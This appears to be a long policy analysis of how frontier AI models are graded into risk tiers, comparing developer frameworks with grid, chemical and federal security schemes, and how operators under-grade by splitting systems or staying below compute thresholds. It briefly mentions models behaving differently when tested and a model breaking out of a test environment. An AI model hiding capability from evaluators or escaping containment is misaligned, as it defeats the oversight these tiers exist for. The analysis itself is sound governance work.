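Google DeepMind's 2026 revision added a warning stage before its existing Critical Capability Levels, which cover the most serious threats. The company has used these earlier Tracked Capability Levels in some areas since 17 April 2026, according to a later update to its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes, says they prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

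Anthropic has made its thresholds less mechanical. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) standard, such as ASL-2 or ASL-3, by comparing the model's capabilities with set thresholds. Version 3.0 replaced this approach in February 2026. The current policy keeps capability thresholds but asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is probably realistic, but it makes a model's tier harder for outsiders to check, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

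### From threat to tier: OpenAI's cyber threshold

OpenAI's decision about its Astra model in August and September 2026 shows how a developer gets from a general danger to a tier.

The process starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm, how, and what they would need. For cyberattacks, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the AI developers' industry body Frontier Model Forum, suggests beginning with the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and looking at historical cases such as the NotPetya malware. The developer then considers which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and how much of this different attackers already have, from novices to the most sophisticated hacking groups. A model is dangerous to the extent that it supplies what those attackers lack.

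The next step is to define thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two for each danger. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the specific conditions for a Critical rating in cybersecurity. A model needs to meet only one of them:

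- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks that use them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material during training, a problem called *contamination*, so it built a new version of the test. This version used 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra performed much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.

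Experts also led tests of Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. Opening a single file in the browser let Astra's attack run commands on the computer.

OpenAI decided Astra's tier in two stages. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it began to apply stricter safeguards. On 1 September, after more testing, it concluded that the model met the threshold. Two days later it released Astra, its first model with a Critical rating. If the company had waited for firm evidence, it would have spent those three and a half weeks working on the model with safeguards designed for a less capable one.

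The evidence in OpenAI's post doesn't exactly match the definition, whose first condition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert assessments described in the post involved a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI had to judge that Astra could do the same to many other systems. That seems reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software. But a developer that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that two targets were not "many". Capability thresholds therefore rely on judgement, much as the MLPS matrix does when it refers to "serious" damage.

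### What a test result proves

A model that writes a working attack during a test is capable of writing one, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

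*Elicitation* is the effort to get the best performance out of a model, and not every developer has promised to make that effort. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the model evaluation organisation METR, found provisions on elicitation in seven company policies and on accountability in twelve.

A score above a threshold is thus much stronger evidence than a score below it. The main exception is contamination, since a model that has memorised the answers will score higher than it should. This is why the result on OpenAI's second set of software flaws was more informative than the perfect score on the first.

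OpenAI's biology tests show how much can depend on the scoring. The company rates a model High if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. As indicators, it uses four sets of questions about laboratory work and compares the model's scores with those of human experts. Astra often refused to answer, so OpenAI also calculated adjusted scores that count each refusal as a correct answer.

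| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra is above the threshold on three of the four tests with adjusted scores but on only two without the adjustment, because its result on the third test depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The two scores on that test differ by the equivalent of 16 of its 60 questions. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution.

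OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but this is true only for refusals. If Astra answered a question incorrectly but would have answered it correctly with better instructions, the adjusted score still counts the answer as wrong.

The thresholds are uncertain too. For the unpublished procedures, OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so it depends on the scores of two or three people. For the Critical rating in biology, where there is less experience to draw on, the company set provisional thresholds using internal discussions and, for three of the four tests, a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. Its closest result was 0.528, against a threshold of 0.600, on a test of predicting how changes to a virus used in gene therapy would affect the virus.

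Even a well-designed set of questions measures danger only indirectly. A model that answers questions about laboratory work may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which novices carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between their success rates is the model's *uplift*. If 10% succeeded without the model and 30% with it, the uplift would be 20 percentage points. OpenAI has run laboratory studies of this kind on earlier models and acknowledges that further studies could change its conclusion about Astra.

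Benchmarks can also become *saturated*, meaning that capable models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI thinks this may have happened to two of its four biology tests. A saturated test can still support a High rating, but it is much less useful for showing that a model is *below* a threshold, because that requires the model to fail a test it could pass if it had the dangerous capability.

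Such tests are becoming scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that developers justify releasing models partly by citing limits on the models' risk, and suggests using unsolved research problems as tests instead. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy had warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected.

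No single test can determine whether a model has crossed certain thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a likely cause. To apply the second condition, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

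METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence METR examined inside the company had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other experts can't easily check METR's conclusion.

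### One tier or a grade for each danger

In the style of FIPS 199, OpenAI's ratings of Astra look like this:

Astra = {(cybersecurity, Critical), (biology and chemistry, High), (self-improvement, below High)}

A regulator could keep the three grades separate, as CNSSI 1253 does for national security systems. Or it could apply the high-water mark, as civilian agencies do, and call Astra a Critical model.

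There is a strong case for using separate grades to decide what users may do. Astra's cyber rating is a good reason to limit who can use it to look for software flaws, but not to impose the strictest limits on biologists, whose questions fall in an area where the model is less dangerous. A single Critical label would either restrict biologists needlessly or leave each developer to work out which restrictions the label was meant to trigger. It would also hide new dangers, because Astra's successor could reach Critical in biology as well without any change in its overall tier.

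For protection against theft, however, the high-water mark is the right rule, and the highest grade has to apply to the whole model. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its capabilities at once, and developers can't protect its cyber skills more strongly than its knowledge of biology. The same rule is right for containment during training, because a model that breaks out of a test environment takes all its capabilities with it.

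It is therefore probably best to give a model a separate grade for each danger. Each grade would determine the restrictions on the model's use, and the highest would determine how well the developer must guard and contain it. This avoids the main drawback of the high-water mark but keeps the rule where the assets are inseparable.

Separate grades can still miss the danger that comes from a combination of abilities. A model that is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at working unsupervised may be more dangerous than either grade indicates. Anthropic's policy deals with this by requiring an overall risk assessment as well as one for each threat. It also treats automated AI research as a special case, because faster progress could bring all the other threats sooner. An overall assessment is more useful than an overall tier, since it can explain how the dangers interact.

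Compute can't support separate grades for different dangers. The number of operations is the same whether a model is good at chemistry or at hacking, so the EU and the two American states each use it to set a single tier. To grade dangers separately, a regulator would have to require tests and decide which dangers to test for. Developers don't currently agree on the list. Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework. Anthropic's table has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the one danger for which OpenAI has given a model its top rating. The same model could therefore be rated Critical for cyberattacks by OpenAI and get no cyber grade from Anthropic.

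## How operators obtain a lower level than they should

A developer that grades its own model also pays for the safeguards the grade requires. Operators of computer systems are in the same position under MLPS, FISMA and NERC CIP. Moving up a level can mean new equipment, background checks and regular inspections, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as the households that would lose power in a blackout. Operators therefore have a reason to *under-grade*, or place a system in a lower level than its risk warrants. The best-documented case comes from the North American electric grid.

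### When utilities chose their own critical assets

The first mandatory CIP standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved in January 2008, had no levels. Under CIP-002, each company used a risk assessment method of its own design to identify its "critical assets", meaning the power plants, substations, control centres and other equipment whose loss would affect the grid's reliability. It then listed the computers essential to those assets. The other standards protected only the computers on that list, so a company that found no critical assets had almost nothing else to do.

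*Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, gave the results of a survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31% of the separate companies that responded had named a critical asset, and 23% had named a critical computer system.

A low overall figure is partly what one would expect from a scheme that sets priorities, since most of the smaller companies registered with NERC own nothing that would rank high for protection. But the results for the companies most likely to own important equipment worried Assante. Only 29% of generation owners and operators and fewer than 63% of transmission owners had named a critical asset.

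Even these figures are hard to interpret. Wellinghoff (2009), FERC's chairman, pointed out in a reply to a congressman (*2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter*) that the survey gave small companies the same weight as large ones. Suppose 100 companies own power plants, and the 29 largest have 90% of the capacity. If only those 29 listed all their important plants, the survey figure would be 29% and the grid would be well covered. If 29 small companies did so instead, the figure would still be 29%, but most of the capacity would be unprotected.

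Assante also described an honest mistake that engineers could make. Engineers design the grid to survive the sudden loss of its most important single component, so they usually conclude that it could cope without a given substation. But an intruder might take over every device in that substation, or in several at once, and misuse the equipment instead of just switching it off. Companies seemed to have started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added assets to the list. Assante suggested that they instead treat every asset as critical until they could rule it out.

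We can't tell from the survey how many companies had nothing to list, how many made this mistake and how many wanted to avoid the cost. FERC had foreseen the risk. When it approved the standards, it ordered NERC to add an outside review of the companies' lists, but 15 months later NERC was still working on it. The companies also had influence over the standards because, as Wellinghoff explained, a new standard needed a two-thirds majority in an industry ballot, and FERC could send a weak standard back but not rewrite it.

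### The move to bright-line criteria

NERC reviewed the companies' methods and concluded that they generally missed critical assets. In February 2011, it proposed to replace them with 17 bright-line criteria. Any transmission equipment operating at 500 kilovolts or more would be critical, for example, as would any power plant with a capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts. FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2011) gives NERC's projections of the effect, which came from industry surveys:

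| Critical assets | Companies' own methods | Bright-line criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Substations at 500 kilovolts or more | 270 | 437 |
| Share of substations at 300 kilovolts or more | 50% | 70% |
| Control centres | 425 | 553 |

The number of large substations on the list would rise by 62%, which suggests that the old approach had left out many. But the criteria would also cover fewer small generators, dropping some that companies had listed voluntarily. FERC asked whether a company could still protect an important asset that fell outside the criteria. It also warned that published criteria would let attackers identify equipment that the mandatory rules don't protect.

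NERC's draft also had no severity rating for a company that left a critical asset off its list, and FERC proposed adding one. The draft did rate failing to produce a list as severe, even if the list would have been empty. In the newest version of the standard, NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the severity of a violation depends partly on how many systems a company has missed or put in too low a category.

Some of the bright lines still left room for judgement. One criterion covered any power plant that a regional planner considered necessary to avoid serious effects on the grid, but it gave the planner no method for deciding. The ISO/RTO Council, which represents regional grid operators, objected that planners would reach different answers, and that a planner who looked at plants one at a time might find none of them necessary and miss a weakness they all shared. The council's members objected partly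 because they feared liability if the job fell to them, but the objection was sound. NERC has kept a very similar criterion in the newest version.

The 2011 criteria never took effect in that form. In 2013, FERC approved Version 5 and let companies move straight to it. Version 5 sorts systems into low, medium and high impact and keeps many of the 2011 criteria as the boundaries between them. According to Power Magazine, a broad range of power plants had virtually no duties under the earlier standards. Now every plant that counts as part of the high-voltage system has at least a low rating. A company can therefore gain less by avoiding a threshold than it could when staying below one meant no regulation.

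### Two 800-megawatt units

The 1,500-megawatt criterion shows how an operator can stay below a fixed threshold by rearranging its equipment. In CIP-002-5.1a, the version now in force, the criterion applies only where the generating units at one location have a combined capacity of at least 1,500 megawatts. A computer system there is medium-impact only if the units share it and it could, within 15 minutes, disrupt some combination of them totalling 1,500 megawatts or more.

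FERC approved the next version in March 2026. It is due to take effect in 2028 with the other new standards described in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC has kept both numbers, but the criterion now refers to "each discrete shared" system, apparently to make clear that a company should judge each system separately.

Take a plant with two 800-megawatt units. The rating of its control systems depends on how the owner has connected them:

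| Arrangement | Output that one system could disrupt | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One control system runs both units | 1,600 megawatts | Medium |
| Each unit has its own control system and they share nothing | 800 megawatts | Low |
| Each unit has its own control system, but one controller supplies fuel to both | 800 megawatts for each control system, 1,600 for the fuel controller | Low for the control systems, medium for the fuel controller |

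The plant generates the same amount of electricity in all three cases. Engineers call the change from the first arrangement to the second a "unit split". It can be a real improvement, because an intruder who takes over one control system can then stop only one unit, and a software fault in one system doesn't spread to the other.

However, units that look separate on a network diagram may still share equipment in the plant. Dale Peterson's *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012), a blog post about the draft of Version 5, lists connections that an owner could overlook, such as shared fuel supply, compressed air, vibration monitoring and switchyard controls. Signals from these often run to whichever controller is nearest. To separate the units properly, the owner has to trace the cables, check all the control logic for dependencies and redesign whatever could affect both units. Peterson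 doubted that many owners would save money this way, because they would be replacing costly but predictable compliance work with open-ended engineering work. The exceptions were mostly older plants with few control systems, or plants that were about to replace them.

The best test of a split is whether someone with full control of one side could affect the other. A split that passes may still leave both sides with a common weakness. If both control systems come from the same supplier and have the same software flaw, or the same engineer logs in to both remotely with the same password, an intruder who can attack one can probably attack the other. The criterion doesn't cover this because it applies only to what each shared system could do by itself.

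FERC has responded by raising the requirements for the lowest level. Its *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) points out that most grid systems are low-impact, but that a coordinated attack on many of them could do far more harm than their ratings suggest. Operators of low-impact systems that outsiders can reach over a network will have to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. These requirements help with common weaknesses and leave an owner with less to gain from a split made only to get the lower rating.

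### Leaving things out of the count

Control centres have a 1,500-megawatt threshold too, based on all the generation that a company runs from the centre within one interconnected grid. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) reports that some companies had left small generators out of the total. The auditors found companies running more than 500 such generators, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes (roughly equivalent to megawatts here). The generators averaged about 3.4 megavolt-amperes each, so none would have looked important individually.

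A year earlier, FERC's *2024 Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2024) dealt with companies that divided one control centre into several by separating its networks. The auditors told them to count separate networks at a single site as one control centre. This makes sense where the same staff run all the networks from the same building, because an intruder who took over their accounts could reach every network. In an earlier set of audits, summarised in Morgan Lewis' *FERC Issues New CIP Compliance Recommendations* (2019), auditors told companies to consider all generation when rating transmission systems, whoever owns it. Otherwise, a group could lower its ratings by spreading its plants among several companies.

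Simple errors can have the same effect. NERC rates many substations by adding up points for their lines, with 700 points for each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts. A substation connected to at least three others is medium-impact if its total exceeds 3,000. Such a substation with five 230-kilovolt lines scores 3,500 and is medium-impact, but if its operator overlooks one line, it scores 2,800 and is rated low-impact.

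NERC (2019) published a case in which a company had rated a substation low, then learned from better data that it should have been medium. The company had originally been mistaken about how the lines connected, according to a digest of enforcement cases by the law firm White & Case. It reported itself and had corrected the problem by May 2017, ten months after the rules became enforceable. The regional regulator called the risk moderate and imposed no penalty. Another company in the digest had no process for identifying its systems. It was still in violation more than three years after the deadline and also paid no penalty.

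In two larger settlements that involved wrong ratings along with many other violations, regulators found no attempt to conceal anything. Most of the documented under-grading on the grid therefore seems to result from poor data and weak procedures. But an operator rarely has a reason to look for errors that save it money, so honest mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time.

### Chemical sites, Chinese networks and federal agencies

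The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) used quantity thresholds from 2007 until the programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023. A site that held a listed chemical above a set amount had to report it to the Department of Homeland Security, which decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers. By the department's count, more than 3,000 sites removed, reduced or changed their holdings. Officials treated this as a success, and it mostly was, because a site that removes a chemical can no longer release it. A site that switches to smaller, more frequent deliveries reduces the risk much less, because some of the risk moves to road transport.

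The department set the tiers, so operators could not simply choose a low one. But in 2011 the department found that an error in its risk model had put several hundred sites in the wrong tier, many of them too high. It also depended on what operators reported. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, estimated in 2015 that operators had misreported how far a dangerous cloud could travel at 44% of about 6,400 sites with a risk of toxic release. Some operators did not report at all. The operator of a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, had never told the department about the ammonium nitrate there. The depot exploded in April 2013, killing 15 people.

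The evidence for MLPS is more indirect. Operators have the most reason to stop at level 2, because yearly police inspections begin at level 3. The rules on system boundaries also give them some choice. A Guangdong hospital, for example, can keep its appointment system at level 2 by running outpatient registration separately. This limits the damage from a break-in if the two systems really have separate accounts and databases, but the separation is only on paper if they share a database. China's regulators evidently expect some operators to choose too low a level, since they require police checks on gradings and minimum levels for broadcasters. These precautions don't show how often under-grading happens.

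The high-water mark gives US federal agencies a reason to split systems, since an agency can save money by moving a high-impact component into its own system. Splitting is often good security, as with power plants, if the agency also separates the networks and accounts. Deliberate under-grading would be hard to prove, because the FIPS 199 definitions are loose enough that an official can usually defend choosing the lower rating. Annual FISMA evaluations also test only a representative subset of an agency's systems, so a doubtful rating outside that subset may go unnoticed.

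### Avoiding an AI tier

AI developers could use close equivalents of all these methods. A developer that tests its model weakly, finds no dangerous capability and assigns a low tier would most closely parallel the 2009 survey. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the model lacked the capability or the tests missed it. OpenAI did the opposite with Astra, tightening its safeguards before it had firm evidence of Critical capability. Assante recommended this approach to the utilities, but OpenAI adopted it under its own framework, and another developer could decide differently.

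A developer can plan a training run to end just below a compute threshold. By the usual estimate, training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. Training it on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25, which is below it. Using 11% less training text probably reduces the model's capability very little. A chemical site that cuts its holdings to avoid a tier becomes safer, but the model trained on less text would be almost as dangerous as the one above the threshold.

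No developer has admitted to doing this. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fall below 10^26 is not evidence of it, since the company wants a lower threshold. Nvidia, however, has designed chips to fit just under a limit. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same processing power but a data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The government dropped the data-rate test a year later.

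**Distilling from a larger model.** In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on examples produced with the help of its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek instead trained the same model directly by reinforcement learning.

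A compute threshold can miss most of the computation behind a model distilled from a larger one. Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, the count includes computation used to generate synthetic training data, but generating the data takes far less computation than training the larger model that produces it. California counts a model's original training run and any later modifications, which seems to leave out the larger model's training when the smaller model is separate. New York's legislature addressed this problem in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before later amendments, by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

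Developers widely use distillation because small models are cheaper to run, not necessarily because they want to avoid regulation, but the effect on the tier is the same either way. A regulator could apply Assante's principle by placing a distilled model in the same tier as the larger model until tests rule out the dangerous capabilities. This would initially put many harmless small models in too high a tier, so the tests would have to be quick and cheap.

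**Splitting a system into components.** A compute threshold applies to each model separately, but an AI product can combine several models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a program called a router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI had ordinary commercial reasons for this design and is not known to have used it to avoid a threshold. But a company could train three specialised models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and connect them with a router. Each model would be below California's threshold, although the whole product took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train.

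The test for power plants also works here if a regulator asks what a person could do through the part that connects the components. A customer who can reach all three models through one account can use their combined abilities, so the developer should test and grade the product as a whole. Separating the models reduces the risk when users can't undo the separation. For example, a developer might remove most knowledge of dangerous viruses from its public model and offer a separate biology model only to laboratories it has checked. The public model would then belong in a lower tier for biology. Neither this arrangement nor correct grading by each developer stops users from combining models from different companies, which is the AI equivalent of a coordinated attack on many low-impact systems.

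**Redefining the threshold.** A company that writes its own framework can change the definition of a tier as its models approach it, or remove a danger from the framework. Companies have made such changes, although their motives are open to dispute. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked four dangers, including persuasion. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for the other three. It removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. GPT-4o had not been close to High, the rating that would have restricted its release, so OpenAI did not need the change to release it.

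A company can also keep the same threshold but reduce what it must do after crossing it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time. The timing matters more here than in OpenAI's case, because Anthropic must have known the standard was about to apply.

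Both companies published their changes, and developers need to revise thresholds as they learn more about testing. But a developer usually knows how capable its next model will be long before anyone else does, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it revised a threshold to correct it or to avoid a higher level. One remedy would be to require developers to grade their models under both the old and the new definitions for a year after any change. A model with a lower grade under the new definition would then be easy to spot, and the developer would have to explain the difference.

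## What each level requires

An operator that grades a system too low avoids some of the safeguards in the control baseline for the correct level. The American and Chinese schemes both publish their baselines but build them differently.

### The American baselines

NIST keeps one catalogue of safeguards, SP 800-53, sorted into 20 families such as access control, staff training and physical protection. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, say it has 1,000 controls. Each entry is either a control, such as logging events, or an enhancement that strengthens a control. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) marks which entries apply at each impact level, and an agency with a moderate-impact system starts with all the entries marked for that level.

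cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an unofficial reference page, counts 149 controls and enhancements for low-impact systems, 287 for moderate and 370 for high. NIST added a few entries to the catalogue in August 2025 but left the baselines alone, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, so no level automatically requires the new ones.

By this count, moving from low to moderate adds 138 entries, and moving from moderate to high adds 83. Underrating a moderate system as low therefore probably saves an agency more work than underrating a high system as moderate. But the count is only a rough guide to the work involved, since writing a logging policy and keeping the logs on a separate machine each count as one entry.

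The logging family shows what the extra entries do:

| Impact level | Entries | What an agency has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | Choose which events to log, record and time-stamp them, protect and review the logs, and respond if logging fails |
| Moderate | 16 | Also record more detail, use automated tools in reviews, compare logs from different sources, and let only some administrators manage the logs |
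| High | 25 | Also store logs on a separate physical system, protect them with cryptography, get real-time alerts when logging fails, and combine logs into a system-wide timeline |

Suppose an intruder takes over an administrator's account at the veterans' hospital, copies the patients' bookings and tries to delete the evidence. At the low level, the log may be on the same machine, where the account can erase it. At the moderate level, the account may not have access to the logs, and staff who compare logs from several sources may notice a gap. At the high level, the intruder would also have to break into a second system and defeat the logs' cryptographic protection. Each higher level therefore protects the hospital against a more capable intruder, although NIST defines the levels by the harm a breach could cause and doesn't say which intruders each baseline should stop.

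### The Chinese baseline

China's national standard for MLPS safeguards, *GB/T 22239-2019* (2019), has a separate chapter for each level. Each chapter lists general requirements, then extra ones for cloud computing, mobile devices, connected devices and industrial control systems. The operator of a level 3 cloud platform can therefore find its obligations in two parts of one chapter. NIST, by contrast, wrote its baselines for all kinds of computing and leaves agencies to adapt them.

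The general requirements cover five technical and five management areas, according to *等保 2.0 时代正式开启，网络安全新规全解析* (2019), a briefing by the accounting firm EY (安永). The technical areas are the physical site, the network, its boundary, the computers, and a centre for managing security. The management areas are policies, organisation, staff, building the system, and running it.

Open Security Architecture's *GB/T 22239-2019 Multi-Level Protection Scheme 2.0 (Level 3)* lists the clauses for level 3. They start with protection against lightning, fire and water damage, and they include the scheme's own procedures, such as grading the system and filing with the police. Logging comes up in separate audit clauses for the network boundary and the computers, and in the clauses on managing audits and central control of security. The list matches each clause to NIST's catalogue and puts the average coverage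 at 77.9%, which suggests that China and the United States ask for many of the same safeguards.

Their counts are not comparable, though. The China Software Testing Center (中国软件评测中心) gives 211 test items for the current standard, apparently at level 3, compared with 290 for the previous one. The lower count does not necessarily mean the standard is weaker, because the revision removed outdated items, rewrote others, and added requirements on new kinds of attack and on personal information.

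The two schemes also differ in how much they leave organizations to decide. All three NIST baselines include a control on keeping logs, but agencies choose how long to keep them unless a law or policy sets the period. Article 23 of the Chinese law, in Eduverse's copy, requires every network operator to keep network logs for at least six months, whatever its level.

The Chinese standard's chapter on level 5 is empty. According to the standard's scope, as translated by Standards of China, level 5 systems have special management and security requirements, which the standard does not describe.

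### Tailoring a baseline

NIST calls its baselines a starting point. It assumes a typical system that has many users, is connected to a network and belongs to an organisation with enough staff and money to protect it. An agency then *tailors* the baseline by removing controls that don't fit, adding others and filling in details such as how long to keep logs.

Some of this is unavoidable. A rule that screens must lock after a few idle minutes makes sense in an office but could be dangerous in an operating theatre. The hospital could instead restrict who enters the room. This would be a *compensating control*, a different safeguard that gives comparable protection. NIST also gives the example of a small organisation that has too few people to divide sensitive duties and might audit its staff more often instead. To use a compensating control, an agency must explain why it couldn't apply the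 original, show how the replacement meets the requirement, and assess and accept the remaining risk.

Tailoring can also undo some of the excess protection that the high-water mark creates. NIST defends the mark on the grounds that a failure in one security objective usually affects the others. For example, an intruder who steals a password can then alter records. But NIST lets an agency downgrade a control that supports only one objective if that objective is rated below the system's overall level and a risk assessment justifies the change. NIST lists 39 controls and enhancements that support only availability and 10 that support only confidentiality. The hospital system with cancer referrals is high for integrity and availability but moderate for confidentiality, so it could downgrade at most those 10.

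The same freedom lets an agency weaken a system's protection without changing its level. NIST accepts cost as a reason for choosing a compensating control. Suppose an agency decides that software for comparing logs is too expensive and has an employee read them once a month instead. The agency might document this as comparable protection, but an intruder could be gone weeks before the employee read the logs.

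NIST forbids agencies to remove controls arbitrarily. They must record a reason for each removal and get a responsible official's approval, but that official works for the agency, which saves money when controls are removed. Two systems at the same level can also end up with quite different safeguards, so an outsider needs to see each system's tailored list of controls as well as its level. An AI regulator should probably require developers to submit an equivalent list, with the reason for each omission.

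Agencies also have to add controls if they face insider threats or *advanced persistent threats*, meaning skilled attackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time. NIST's baselines do not assume either threat, although even the low baseline includes staff training on insider threats. Insiders and these attackers are the people most likely to steal a frontier model, so a developer that adopted the high baseline unchanged would be using controls that were not chosen with its main adversaries in mind.

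### How exact the requirements should be

Mitch and colleagues distinguish three ways to write a security requirement. A *prescriptive* requirement tells the operator what to do, such as keeping logs for six months. An *outcome-based* requirement sets a goal, such as being able to reconstruct any break-in, and lets the operator decide how to reach it. A *risk-informed* requirement depends on the threats an operator faces, so a company that criminals often attack would have to keep more logs than a company they ignore.

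Prescriptive rules work best when operators are similar. The payment card industry can give merchants and processors detailed rules on network access and testing because they handle similar data. A security manager told the RAND team that the exact rules for contractors with classified information were easier to understand and follow. Others found prescriptive rules too rigid, and one expert warned that organisations complete the checklist and assume they are secure.

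The American chemical programme, CFATS, mostly took the outcome-based approach and set 18 performance standards for high-risk sites. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would be awkward on an open campus, while controlling who enters the building could achieve the same goal more cheaply.

Flexible rules require someone to judge whether each operator's plan is good enough, and inspectors can disagree. The rules can still become outdated. A 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade.

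Risk-informed rules require operators to understand their own risks. Under HIPAA, the American law that protects health records, small medical practices struggled to complete the required risk assessments because they lacked the expertise. Larger organisations can complete these assessments more easily, but they also have more scope to argue that their risks are low.

Many schemes combine the three. CFATS had fixed quantity thresholds but let high-risk sites propose their own safeguards. The payment card rules are prescriptive, but a company can use an alternative if it shows that the alternative meets the same objective.

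The RAND team conducted case studies and 17 interviews, but it had too little public data on security performance to say which approach protects systems best. Its findings therefore mostly concern how easily operators can comply and how easily regulators can check them. On those grounds, AI is a good candidate for a mixture of security plans written by developers and protections prescribed by regulators. There are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could review each one's plan, which would be impractical for the more than one million organisations under HIPAA. These developers also have the money and staff to write serious plans. Because they all store model weights on computers, a regulator could also reasonably prescribe some basic protections.

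### RAND's security levels for model weights

An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attacker a developer should be able to withstand:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
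| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

These levels are defined by outcomes, but the report also recommends preliminary measures that should roughly achieve each one. RAND's advice includes keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running a programme to detect insider threats. Nevo and colleagues thought that level 5 was not yet achievable and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

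Defining levels by attacker fixes a weakness of the impact-based baselines, whose "high-impact" label doesn't show which attackers a company should be able to stop. A regulator who learns that a company has reached level 3 knows that criminals should fail to steal its weights but that a determined state might succeed.

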